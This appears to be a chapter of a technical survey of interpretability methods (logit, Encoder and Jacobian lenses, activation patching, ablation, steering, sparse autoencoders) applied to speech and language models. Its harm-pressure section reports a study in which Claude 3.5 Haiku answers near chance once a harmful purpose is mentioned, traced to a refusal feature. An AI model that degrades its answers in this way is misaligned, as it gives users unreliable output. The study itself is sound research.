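
A probe can only find a property that somebody thought to look for. A lens doesn't need a list of candidates, because it draws on the model's whole vocabulary. The oldest one, the logit lens, comes from a 2020 blog post by a writer known as nostalgebraist. It applies the unembedding matrix U to the residual stream h at a middle layer, as if that layer were the last:

> logit lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(h))

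where "norm" is the rescaling that the model always does before its output step. This works reasonably well in late layers because each layer only adds to the stream. If the remaining layers add little, the stream is already close to its final form.

Glazer and colleagues applied the logit lens to the decoders of Whisper and Qwen2-Audio, using 100 recordings in each of six languages. The probability of the token that the model eventually produced was low until about layer 20, then rose sharply. From about layer 25, the other leading candidates sounded more like that token. At that stage, the decoder seems to be selecting between words that could fit the same sound, such as "rice" and "lice".

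The same experiment shows that early readings can be misleading. In Whisper, the lens gives one token a probability of essentially 1 at layer 1, but this high probability disappears in the layers that follow. The output step is probably reading numbers that are not yet in the form it normally receives, since layer 1 can hardly have determined the transcript.

### The Encoder Lens

A speech encoder has no vocabulary, so the logit lens doesn't work on it. Glazer and colleagues' Encoder Lens uses the decoder instead. It takes the activations of an intermediate encoder layer, skips the remaining encoder layers, applies the encoder's final rescaling step, and passes the result to the decoder. Repeating this for each layer gives a series of transcripts.

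They tested it on 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese. One Spanish speaker begins "Todo el día de hoy" ("All day today") and goes on to describe being tormented by thoughts of death. With Qwen2-Audio, the outputs included:

| Encoder layer | Output |
|---|---|
| 19 | "Kids are talking by the door" |
| 25 | "tudor eliot" |
| 27 | A sentence about a director of photography called "todd elmore" |
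| 28 | "toda la day i'm sad and lonely" |
| 30 | Nearly the full Spanish text, with "suffering" in place of "shrouds covered in blood" |
| 31 | The correct text |

"Tudor eliot" and "todd elmore" are close to how "Todo el" sounds to an English listener. The sounds seem to become usable first, then the language, then the exact words.

But the decoder wasn't trained on intermediate layers, so its output mixes what the layer contains with text that comes from the decoder itself. The sentence "Kids are talking by the door" appeared in the output at least once for 390 of the 400 recordings, whatever their language. Glazer and colleagues suspect that it comes from a collection of acted emotional speech, which Qwen2-Audio may have memorised.

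Layers 0 to 22 of Whisper's decoder mostly gave empty text or punctuation. Between layers 20 and 27, the transcript sometimes started correctly but continued with invented text. For example, layer 26 transcribed "Yes, I need repose" as "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." From layer 27, about 60% of the recordings produced repetition loops, and only the last two layers gave fluent, correct transcripts. Qwen2-Audio, by contrast, usually transcribed correctly from any of its last five layers.

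If the two systems share an encoder, these differences must come from the decoders. A loop at layer 30 then doesn't mean that the words are missing there, since Qwen2-Audio's decoder can often extract them. A good transcript from the Encoder Lens is fairly strong evidence that the layer contains the words, but a bad one may only mean that this decoder can't extract them.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens assumes that a direction in the residual stream means the same thing at every layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, drops this assumption. Its Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a small change at a middle layer typically changes the end of the calculation. It then uses that measurement to translate the activation.

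A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one output number per unit of change in one input number. Here, the input is the stream h at layer ℓ and position t, and the output is the stream at the final layer, at the same position or a later one, t′:

> Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over t, all t′ ≥ t, and 1,000 prompts
>
> J-lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(Jₗ · h))

Suppose the stream has only two entries, which at the final layer are the logits of "fish" and "rice", in that order. At layer 10, the stream is (1, 0), so the logit lens ranks "fish" first. Suppose also that the later layers typically keep the first entry and add three times its value to the second. Then Jₗ turns (1, 0) into (1, 3), and the J-lens ranks "rice" first. If the later layers changed nothing, Jₗ would leave every vector unchanged, and the two lenses would give the same ranking.

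The averaging is meant to separate what an activation generally makes the model likely to write from its effect in one prompt. Including later positions lets the J-lens also find words that the model isn't about to write. Anthropic's researchers used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens by default, but ten sequences were enough to beat the older lenses at finding intermediate steps in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

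To answer a prompt about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, the model has to get from the description to Mars, and from Mars to red, but "Mars" appears in neither the question nor the answer. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens found the last two but gave meaningless fragments in earlier layers. Researchers train the tuned lens to predict the model's final output from each layer, so it showed "red" from early on and mostly missed the intermediate step, "Mars". On the arithmetic prompt (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens's top-ranked result was 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers.

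Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the J-lens found more of these concepts than either alternative. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of the sets, including the multi-step factual questions.

Finding a concept still doesn't show that the model uses it. In an experiment from the same paper, researchers gave Claude Spanish passages that never name the language. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens whether they asked the model to continue the text, name its language or name a famous author in that language. They then replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for an author. It still continued the text in fluent Spanish, so that task didn't depend on the "Spanish" direction, even though the word was just as readable there.

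Some questions require an intermediate step that the model doesn't state. Replacing the J-lens direction for that step with the direction for a different one led the model to the answer that followed from the new step in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on Haiku 4.5. So the J-lens often, but not always, finds directions that affect the model's answer.

### What the Jacobian lens misses

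In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. Anthropic's researchers couldn't tell whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read it. *R-Lens* suggests that the lens is at least part of the problem. It argues that errors build up as the slopes are calculated backwards through many layers, and it limits them by holding certain factors constant, such as the rescaling in each layer. In a question about the capital of the country sushi comes from, its version of the lens found "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens didn't find it until layer 14. Many of its other early readings only named the current word or a similar one, so they don't prove that the early layers do much reasoning. The readings didn't improve for the smallest models tested.

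Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented a further refinement, the J++ lens, in the October *Circuits Updates*. The J-lens weights every position equally in its average, although some positions produce very noisy slopes. The J++ lens instead sorts each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which in practice mostly remove the bad clusters. The J++ lens also adopts the R-lens change and filters out spurious words. It still uses one table per layer, so it is no harder to use. In their tests, it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either predecessor, but they ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results from a lab meeting.

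The J-lens also can't name concepts longer than one token. "Prompt injection", an attack hidden in a text, appears as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. The paper includes an extension for longer phrases, which it presents as open to improvement. Even a perfect list of words wouldn't show how the words relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a correct thought about spiders or a muddled one. The concepts the lens picks out also account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations, so when a concept doesn't appear in a reading, that is only weak evidence that it is absent.

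It is unclear how well the method works on small models. *J-Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a failed replication on GPT-2. The J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested, and using 150 sequences instead of 30 hardly helped. This is consistent with the results on Claude, where the J-lens was also worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token, but it is a reason to test the lens on known cases before relying on it in a new model.

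### Words inside a speech model

*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) examines models that use one vocabulary for text and sound. Developers train them on sentences that switch between the two. For example, "The monkey climbed" might be text, the next few words speech tokens, and "tree" text again. Developers train the models only to predict the next token, not to transcribe. Yet when the models process speech, lenses show the written form of the current word in the middle layers. The researchers call this implicit transcription.

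In one model based on Llama 3.2, the logit lens gave most of the probability to speech tokens in layers 0 to 2, to text tokens from there to layer 25, and to speech tokens again in the last three. To check that the text matched what the speaker said, the researchers used the logit lens, a linear probe and a "latent lens", which looks for the written word whose average activation is most similar. They counted a word as found if it was among the top ten candidates at any point in the spoken word, in any layer:

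| Method | 282 synthesised prompts | Natural speech |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61.9% | 71.7% |
| Latent lens | 68.1% | 40.3% |
| Linear probe | 87.7% | 89.4% |

This test is lenient because it allows ten guesses per speech token in each of 28 layers. For a word that covers ten tokens, that makes 2,800 guesses, though many will be repeats. Common words could turn up by chance, so the researchers ran the same test on words that were equally frequent in text but had not been spoken. These words scored much lower with all three methods.

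The effect depends on training. In the researchers' own version of the model, which started from a text model and was then trained on interleaved data, the logit lens found 48.8% of words. It found 3.8% without interleaving, and 2.2% with interleaving but random starting weights. Raising the interleaved share of the training data from two-thirds to five-sixths cut the figure from 49.1% to 2.7%.

The hidden transcript builds up as the word is spoken. "White" first appears as "why", "kingdom" as "king" and "Pakistan" as "pack". Some errors persist, such as "line" for "lime". Likely continuations also appear, such as "London" after a spoken prompt about the capital of the United Kingdom. Sternberg and colleagues found no consistent order between transcription and prediction.

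Models with more readable hidden transcripts also did better on spoken factual questions, with a rank correlation of 0.70. That could mean the transcripts help them retrieve facts, or just that better training improves both. Sternberg and colleagues didn't alter the transcripts to see whether the answers changed.

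## Changing internal states to find causes

To test whether an answer depends on something a probe or lens can read, an experimenter has to change the activations, let the rest of the model run as usual, and see what happens to the output.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. Suppose a chatbot correctly names Springfield as the capital of Illinois, and an investigator wants to know where in the model the word "capital" takes effect. The experiment has four steps:

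1. **Clean run.** Give the model "The capital of Illinois is" and save its activations. The score is the logit of "Springfield" minus the logit of "Chicago", say +4.
2. **Altered run.** Give it "The largest city in Illinois is". Chicago is now ahead, and the score is −2.
3. **Patched run.** Run the altered prompt again, but replace the residual stream at the word "is" in layer 15 with the one saved from the clean run. The later layers continue from there, and the score comes out at +2.5.
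4. **Recovery.** Divide the change caused by the patch by the whole difference between the two prompts:

> recovery = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 75%

Repeating the patch at every layer and position shows where the difference between the prompts matters. Patching at earlier words requires two prompts with the same number of tokens, so the positions line up. The prompts also need clearly different scores, because if the clean and altered scores are only 0.05 apart, a shift of 0.04 counts as 80% recovery.

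Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, matched their prompts token by token. They wrote 45 short Python programs and changed a word or two in each so that what the code did no longer matched its name or comment. Four language models predicted the programs' output, and the changes lowered their accuracy by an average of 39.7 percentage points. Patching at the changed word recovered about 100% of the difference, with the strongest effect around layer 2. Patching at the last token also recovered about 100%, around layers 23 to 26.

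Those two results were almost guaranteed, because patching the changed word near the start of the model is nearly the same as swapping the prompts, and the last position in the final layer determines the next token by itself. The new finding was that a few other tokens carried the information in between, around layers 10 and 11. The median recovery there was 52%, and half of the runs had at most one such token.

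### Sufficient and necessary

Copying a clean state into the altered run, as in the Springfield experiment, tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer. The reverse, copying an altered state into the clean run, tests whether the clean state is necessary to keep the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results.

Suppose a model writes "Prize" only if one part detects "Nobel" and another detects "Peace". Breaking either part removes "Prize", and if both are broken, restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Suppose instead that two attention heads can each supply "Springfield" without the other. Breaking only one head doesn't remove "Springfield", and if both are broken, restoring either one brings it back.

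| | Restore one part in the altered run | Break one part in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs both parts | No effect | Loses the answer |
| Either part is enough | Restores the answer | No effect |

Language models contain backup attention heads that contribute little until another head is disabled, then partly compensate for it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, disabling a head that normally adds 3 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.9, so a small effect from disabling a component doesn't prove that the component is unimportant.

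Restoring a late component's clean activation may be sufficient to recover the output only because that activation already includes the results of all the earlier steps. Path patching helps by letting a change in one part affect just one later component, which shows whether the two are directly connected.

### Ablation, steering and gradient shortcuts

Ablation switches off part of a model by replacing that part's output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. It doesn't require a second prompt, but it removes everything the part does, including functions unrelated to the behavior being studied. Damage to almost any part might change the output, so a fair test compares the result with the effect of switching off the same number of randomly chosen parts.

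*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) switched off attention heads in five multimodal models and measured how often the models hallucinated on 500 new examples. Switching off the heads that an earlier patching analysis had linked to hallucination lowered the rate, and switching off those linked to resisting it raised the rate. Switching off random heads barely changed it.

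Patching needs similar controls. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares each patch with a patch on random attention heads and with a patch from a prompt that follows the same rule but uses different words. The real patch must have a larger effect than both.

Steering adds a chosen direction d to an activation h:

> h becomes h + α · d

The direction is often the difference between a model's average activations on two kinds of input, such as angry and neutral speech, and α sets the strength. Steering tests whether a direction can control the output. A large enough change in almost any direction might do so, so random directions of the same length are a useful comparison.

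Patching is slow on large models. Whisper-large-v3's decoder has 640 cross-attention heads, so testing them one at a time takes 640 runs per clip. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass:

> estimated effect = (clean activation − altered activation) · gradient of the score

If one number in an activation is 3 higher in the clean run, and the score rises by 0.5 per unit, the estimated effect of patching that number is 1.5. Like gradient times input, this method fails when the gradient changes between the two values, so it works best for choosing a shortlist to test with real patches.

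### A question with a harmful purpose

*Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study at Anthropic, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 questions with two possible answers each. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a statement that the user would do something harmful with the answer.

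They considered three explanations. The statement did not seem to change which answer the model represented as correct. A feature (a direction that stands for one recognisable property) linked to correct answers was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases. A late layer did not seem to reverse a correct choice either, because the attention heads that normally pick out the right option were already often attending to the wrong one.

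The evidence fits the third explanation, that a refusal feature interferes with those heads. This feature is usually active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Steering against it raised the number of correct answers from 62 to 120, restoring accuracy to 93%. Steering only its effect on the queries of some middle-layer heads gave the same result.

This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the errors on these questions and that it acts through attention. To show that the feature is also sufficient to cause errors, the researchers would have to add it to harmless questions and check whether accuracy falls.

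The 48.1% score is about what guessing would produce, which matches the researchers' finding that the heads gave the two options similar amounts of attention. The score also doesn't show that the model was strategically giving wrong answers, since a model that always did so would score close to 0%.

The proposed mechanism also has gaps. The refusal feature works together with features that detect harmful phrases, so weakening those features on the correct option should improve accuracy, but it didn't do so consistently. Strengthening them on the wrong option restored accuracy to 81%. The refusal feature also interacted with parts of the activations that the known features don't capture. The researchers present these results as preliminary.

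### Tone of voice that models represent but don't use

"He is on the lilo" can be a statement or a question, depending on how the speaker's pitch moves. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, investigated why audio-language models often miss such cues. They distinguish three types of failure:

- **Not perceived.** The speech encoder or adapter loses the cue.
- **Misinterpreted.** The cue reaches the language model, which represents the wrong category.
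- **Underused.** The language model represents the right category, but its answer doesn't fully reflect it.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-multimodal, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio on three collections of recordings. In one, 72 speakers of UK dialects read short sentences as questions and as statements. In the other two, CREMA-D and VESUS, actors say the same lines in a happy, sad, angry or neutral voice, so the words don't reveal the emotion. DeSTA's training data included CREMA-D, so the researchers didn't test it on that collection, leaving 11 combinations of model and task.

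To test whether the cue survives the audio stage, the researchers trained linear probes on each adapter's output and tested them on new speakers. As a control, they repeated this using encoders with random weights. For Qwen, Audio Flamingo and DeSTA, the probes scored 19 to 35 percentage points higher with the trained encoders than with the random ones. Phi-4 kept the difference between questions and statements, but on CREMA-D and VESUS its emotion probes did no better than the random control, so its failures on emotion start before the language model.

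To test whether the language model represents the right category, the researchers applied the logit lens at the position where the answer begins. In eight of the 11 combinations, the words for the categories, such as "question" and "statement", separated the recordings well at the best layer, with scores from 0.81 to 1.00 (0.5 is chance). The other three scored between 0.56 and 0.63.

A second test measured how much information a linear classifier could extract from the same layer. With shuffled labels, it extracted almost none. With the real labels, it extracted at least 1.49 of a possible 2 bits for the emotions that the lens could read. For questions and statements, it extracted 0.23 to 0.41 of a possible 1 bit in every model except DeSTA, and the margin of error for Audio Flamingo included zero. The count of eight therefore depends partly on trusting the lens.

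**Does the answer reflect it?** The researchers gave each model the bare transcript, then the audio, then the transcript with a written cue such as "(asking a question)". They measured how often the model recognised a category and calculated how much of the possible improvement the audio provided:

> share used = (audio − transcript) / (transcript with cue − transcript)

| Model | Question or statement | Emotion, CREMA-D | Emotion, VESUS |
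|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36% | 48% | 24%* |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31% | 23%* | 16%* |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30% | 92% | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0% | left out | 59% |

*The lens could not reliably read the cue.

Audio Flamingo used nearly all of the cue on CREMA-D. Peng and Nuchged classify the other seven readable combinations as underuse.

DeSTA is the most extreme case. The linear classifier separated its questions from its statements perfectly, yet the model answered "statement" every time. This is possible because separating two groups only requires their scores to differ. If DeSTA's score for "question" minus its score for "statement" were −3 for real questions and −10 for real statements, the groups would be easy to tell apart, but the model would always answer "statement" because both differences are negative.

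Peng and Nuchged then changed the activation at the answer position, in the layer where the lens worked best. They first steered it along the average difference between two categories. After they split the emotions into happy or sad and neutral or angry, the answer scores moved in the expected direction in all 18 combinations. They also replaced the activation with one from a matching recording by the same speaker in the opposite tone. All 36 average shifts, two per combination, were in the expected direction. As a control, they made the same swap at layer 1 in Qwen and Phi-4, and it had almost no effect.

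Steering could also change the answers. When choosing between angry and neutral in CREMA-D, Qwen recognised 36.6% of the angry recordings without steering and all of them at a steering strength of 2. Recognition reached 100% in 15 of the 18 combinations.

But the researchers point out that strong steering also switched some neutral recordings to "angry". A model that called every recording angry would also recognise 100% of the angry ones. Strong steering similarly pushes answers towards "angry" without restoring the model's ability to tell angry from neutral.

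The steering was also likely to work. The researchers chose the layer because the model's output matrix could already separate the categories there. In Qwen, this was layer 26 of 28, so close to the output that adding the difference between the categories should raise the matching word's score almost directly. The experiment shows that the state can control the answer, but not how much the unedited model relies on it.

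In DeSTA, patching in a question's state raised the score for "question" by 7.15, while steering raised it by only 0.29 per unit of strength. Peng and Nuchged attribute the failure of steering to DeSTA's bias towards "statement", but a fixed bias can't explain the gap between the two figures. If the larger figure is right, tone already has a big effect on DeSTA's scores, but not big enough to overcome the bias. Moving the threshold between the two answers might then help more than a better speech encoder.

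Replacing the states at every position, instead of only the answer position, gave uneven results. In Phi-4, swaps in both directions raised the score for "question", by 3.19 and 1.65. If both recordings filled the same number of positions, each swap would exactly reproduce the donor recording's run, and the two directions would produce equal and opposite shifts. But two recordings of the same sentence rarely have the same length, so their positions don't line up, which probably explains the result.

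### Repetition loops in Whisper

If someone says "hey" ten times, Whisper may write it hundreds of times. Glazer and colleagues collected 102 English and Japanese clips that tend to trigger such repetition. In each decoder layer, they replaced the output of one component with its output on clean speech, or with zeros.

Only cross-attention, the step that reads the audio, made a measurable difference. Patching it in layer 23 stopped the loop in 76% of cases, and layer 18 accounted for another 13%. Changing a single head in layer 18 reduced repetition by 78.1%. That figure can't be a share of 102 clips, so it may measure the amount of repeated text or come from a smaller set.

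If the head's effect is anywhere near that large, many loops can be stopped in either layer, and neither layer is the only place where they start. Glazer and colleagues suggest that the decoder first loses its connection to the audio, and that self-attention, which draws on the text so far, then keeps the loop going. During one loop, the output of cross-attention in layer 18 started strong and faded, while the output of self-attention stayed strong.

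*Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another type of speech model, where attention at hallucinated words goes overwhelmingly to text rather than audio. These observations fit the suggested order of events, but the patches only confirm that cross-attention is involved. The head may also help with normal transcription, so any plan to disable it should include a test on ordinary speech.

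### "White lice" and white noise

Glazer and colleagues also patched the sentences in which a model replaced an unlikely word with a likely one, such as "white lice" with "white rice". They mixed activations from white noise into one component at a time:

> patched = (1 − α) · original + α · noise

Surprisingly, this often made the model write the word that was actually spoken:

| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
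|---|---|---|
| Sentences with the error | 153 | 251 |
| Corrected by a patch anywhere | 136 | 176 |
| Corrected by a patch in the encoder | 130 | 171 |
| Corrected by a patch in the decoder | 126 | 147 |

The paper concludes that the encoder represents which words are likely as well as information about sound, and so can bias the transcript. That may be right, but these results are weak evidence for it. In Whisper, at least 120 of the 136 corrected sentences could be corrected by patching either the encoder or the decoder, so the patches don't show where the error begins.

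White noise also differs from the sentence in every respect, so it isn't clear what the patch removed. The study seems to count a sentence as corrected if any one of many patches worked. When "rice" and "lice" have similar scores, any general disturbance could switch the output from one to the other by chance. Applying the same patches to sentences that the model transcribed correctly would help to check this. If just as many of those became wrong, the noise was probably only changing outputs where the scores were close.

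A better reference input would be the same voice saying "white lice" in a sentence about a school outbreak. That would change the expected word but keep the sound of the phrase nearly the same.

### Where sound joins text

In *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, Chen, Huang and Lee (2026) used silence as the reference input. They asked five models to identify an animal, an emotion, a speaker's gender or a language from a recording, with prompts that ended in words such as "The speaker's gender is". They then ran the models on silence and patched in the text tokens' states from the original run, one layer at a time. The audio positions still contained silence, so the recovery of the original answer shows how much information about the sound had already reached the text tokens by that layer.

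Recovery rose gradually in two versions of DeSTA and levelled off after layer 15. In two Qwen models, it stayed near zero in the early layers and rose sharply from about layer 18. For emotion and gender, recovery peaked earlier in Voxtral than in the other models. When the researchers patched one token at a time, the last token had the largest effect. For some tasks, the words listing the options, such as "male, female", also had an effect in the middle layers.

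The large effect of the last token follows partly from the design of a transformer, as it did with the Python programs. The depth at which recovery begins is more informative, but the sharp rise in Qwen may be partly due to how Chen and colleagues scored recovery. They used probability, which can turn a modest rise in the logit difference into a sudden jump.

Chen and colleagues argue that silence is a neutral input that removes the information in the audio but keeps the number of audio tokens the same. They also excluded questions that the models answered correctly with silence, which was sensible because audio-language models can often guess answers from the text. According to *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?* (2026), the stronger methods of extra training raised scores on one audio benchmark by about seven percentage points even when silence replaced the recordings.

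Adding silence to a model's input can change its answers. In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) gave models written questions that needed no audio, then added five seconds of silence. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B solved 79.15% of the maths problems both times, but 10.2% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For Phi-4-multimodal, 13.0% changed. Quiet noise had about the same effect, changing 9.6% and 14.4% of answers respectively.

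Replacing the recording with silence also removes more than the speaker's gender. If a patch then restores the answer "female", it may have restored information about gender or only the fact that somebody was speaking. Using a recording of a man saying the same words instead of silence would isolate gender, much as Peng and Nuchged isolated tone.

### States that never occur naturally

An edited activation may be one that the model would never produce on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations of two numbers that always lie within a circle. If the radius is 1, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. They prove that patching individual numbers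 will eventually create such states unless the natural activations fill a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three common methods produced unnatural states in real language models.

An unnatural state is harmless if its unusual features don't affect the later layers. But it can activate pathways the model doesn't normally use. The output may then change as predicted, but for the wrong reason, or the edit may have side effects that the experiment doesn't reveal.

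Replacing a whole vector with one from a real run, as in the Springfield example, is relatively safe, although its combination with the surrounding states may still be new. Strong steering is riskier, and Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply a feature's value by up to 15. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tests one response, which is to steer along the curved surface on which natural activations lie instead of in a straight line. Grant and colleagues instead add a penalty for unnatural states when they train the intervention. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this made the edited states more natural without making the intervention less accurate.

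The study of tone may have this problem. Peng and Nuchged also used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of features, and changed between 33 and 102 features in each combination. This let the models recognise nearly all recordings in the target category in 17 of 18 combinations. But the rewriting isn't exact, and in Qwen it seems to have raised the share of recognised questions from 14% to 46% before they changed any features, although the two figures may come from slightly different tests.

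## Breaking activations into features and neurons

Peng and Nuchged needed sparse autoencoders to get features they could edit. Editing neurons would have been simpler, since every model already has them, but many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. Researchers have spent years building substitutes for neurons. In late 2026, some of them began to argue that these substitutes were unnecessary.

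### More properties than neurons

A neuron that responds to unrelated things is called polysemantic. The most famous example, which Cammarata describes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that each property is a pattern across several neurons and that these patterns overlap.

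Suppose a layer has only two numbers but has to represent three properties of a recording:

| Property | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Laughter | 1 | 0 |
| Doorbell | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| French | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To measure a property, a later layer multiplies the activation by that property's row, entry by entry, and adds the products. If there is only a doorbell, this gives 1 for the doorbell and −0.5 for the other two, and the layer can ignore negative results. If somebody laughs as the bell rings, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and laughter and doorbell both come out at 0.5 instead of 1. This error is called interference. The arrangement works well as long as the properties rarely occur together. But the first number changes for all three properties, so someone who studies it alone won't be able to name it after one of them.

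*Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022) used small networks to trace exactly how polysemantic neurons arise. Real language models seem to have both polysemantic and more specialized neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked for more than 100 properties in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers represented many of these properties with combinations of neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single property.

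### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the rows of a table like the one above from the activations alone. It is a small network with two steps:

> f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)
>
> x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation x into a list f, which has one number per feature and is usually several times longer than x. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as x̂ by adding up the directions of the remaining features, which are the columns of W_dec. In one common version, training adjusts all the weights to minimise

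> ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on active features, weighted by λ. Many newer versions drop the penalty and limit the number of active features directly. TopK keeps only the k largest features for each activation. BatchTopK keeps an average of k per activation across a batch, so a complicated activation can use more features than a simple one.

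In our example, suppose the decoder has learned the three correct directions, and the encoder measures each property as the later layer did and sets negative results to zero. Together they reconstruct a lone doorbell perfectly. When laughter and a doorbell occur together, the encoder gets 0.5 for each, so the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), half of the true activation, with a squared error of 0.25.

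The autoencoder is trained without labels, only to reconstruct activations accurately from few active features. Researchers hope that the model also uses the directions the autoencoder learns, but training doesn't test this, so they have to label and test the features afterwards. To label a feature, they usually collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and ask a person or a language model what the inputs have in common. To test the results, they can put the autoencoder's reconstructions back into the model and measure how much its performance drops, check whether a label predicts where its feature is active on new inputs, or change a feature and observe the output. They can also train an autoencoder on a network with random weights as a control.

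### Features in Whisper and HuBERT

The most thorough study of speech encoders so far is *AudioSAE*, by Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026). (Aparin also led the separate study on steering Whisper-large-v3.) They trained autoencoders on every encoder layer of Whisper-small and HuBERT-base, using about 2,800 hours of audio that was roughly 40% speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds. Each autoencoder represents a vector of 768 numbers using about 50 active features at a time, out of 6,144.

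If features reflect the model, training the autoencoder again from a different random start should produce many of the same ones. Aparin and colleagues counted two features as the same if the frames where both were active made up more than half of the frames where either was. They report that over 50% of features recurred. Their tables make this comparison only for HuBERT, and the result depends on the layer and the audio:

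| Features that recurred, by HuBERT layer | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Music | 6% | 25% | 41% | 55% | 37% |
| Other sounds | 7% | 23% | 37% | 44% | 30% |

The headline figure is right for speech in the deeper layers, but more than 90% of first-layer features depend on the random start. Features also differ between models. At most 3% of HuBERT's features matched one in the same layer of Whisper.

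Some features activate on recognisable sounds. Aparin and colleagues found features for laughter, sighs and sneezes, and two in HuBERT that mark where speech begins and ends. The best feature for whispering had an F1 score of 0.6, which is useful but still means many errors. They found no single reliable feature for breathing or animal sounds.

They also labelled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme accounted for most of the frames in which the feature was active. On new recordings, at least one active feature had the right label in 92% of frames for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. This is a lenient test, since dozens of features can be active in a frame and only one has to be right.

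### Erasing a vowel

If each feature stood for one property, deleting a few features would remove that property and leave the others intact. Aparin and colleagues tested this on recordings of five people saying the letters of the alphabet. They deleted HuBERT's features one at a time, starting with those most informative about the letter "A", and retrained a classifier each time. Recognition of "A" almost disappeared after 1,152 deletions, or 19% of the features. Recognition of other vowels held up until more than 27% were gone.

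In this experiment, removing 19–27% of the features erased "A" but left the other vowels readable. The paper's summary instead describes this range as the share of features one has to remove to erase a concept. Erasing accent took about 2,000 features, or a third of the total. In text models, by contrast, deleting tens of features can remove a concept such as gender or occupation, according to earlier work that Aparin and colleagues cite.

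The figure also depends on the classifier. A standard classifier, with a penalty on large weights, could no longer identify the vowel after only 160–400 deletions. Aparin and colleagues prefer the higher number because a classifier with this penalty can miss information that is still there. But their classifier without the penalty had more features than training examples and was numerically unstable. Recognising a vowel, by contrast, took only one or two features. A feature can therefore detect a sound very well while hundreds of others carry the same information, so deleting it may not affect the output.

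### Fewer false speech detections

Whisper estimates the probability that a clip contains no speech. Aparin and colleagues counted a false detection whenever this estimate fell below 0.5 for a clip without speech. They trained a classifier to predict false detections from the features in one layer of Whisper-small, took the 100 features with the largest weights, and pushed each one in the opposite direction. For comparison, they steered with a single direction, the average difference between clips with and without false detections.

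| | Musan | FSD50K | WHAM | Word error rate on real speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33% | 26% | 51% | 5.2% |
| Single direction | 20% | 15% | 32% | 5.3% |
| 100 features, strength 1 | 12% | 9% | 14% | 5.5% |
| 100 features, strength 3 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 98.4% |

At strength 1, the average rate of false detections fell by about 70%. At strength 3, false detections nearly disappeared, but Whisper could barely transcribe.

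The 70% reduction is based on Whisper's no-speech estimate, not on a count of the words it invented. Steering could raise that estimate without stopping the decoder from writing a sentence, so showing a 70% cut in speech hallucinations would require counting the words. Some of the improvement came from the autoencoder itself. According to the appendix, passing the activations through it without steering lowered the rate on WHAM from 51% to 36%, which the researchers couldn't explain.

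### Parkinson's disease, and voices in codecs

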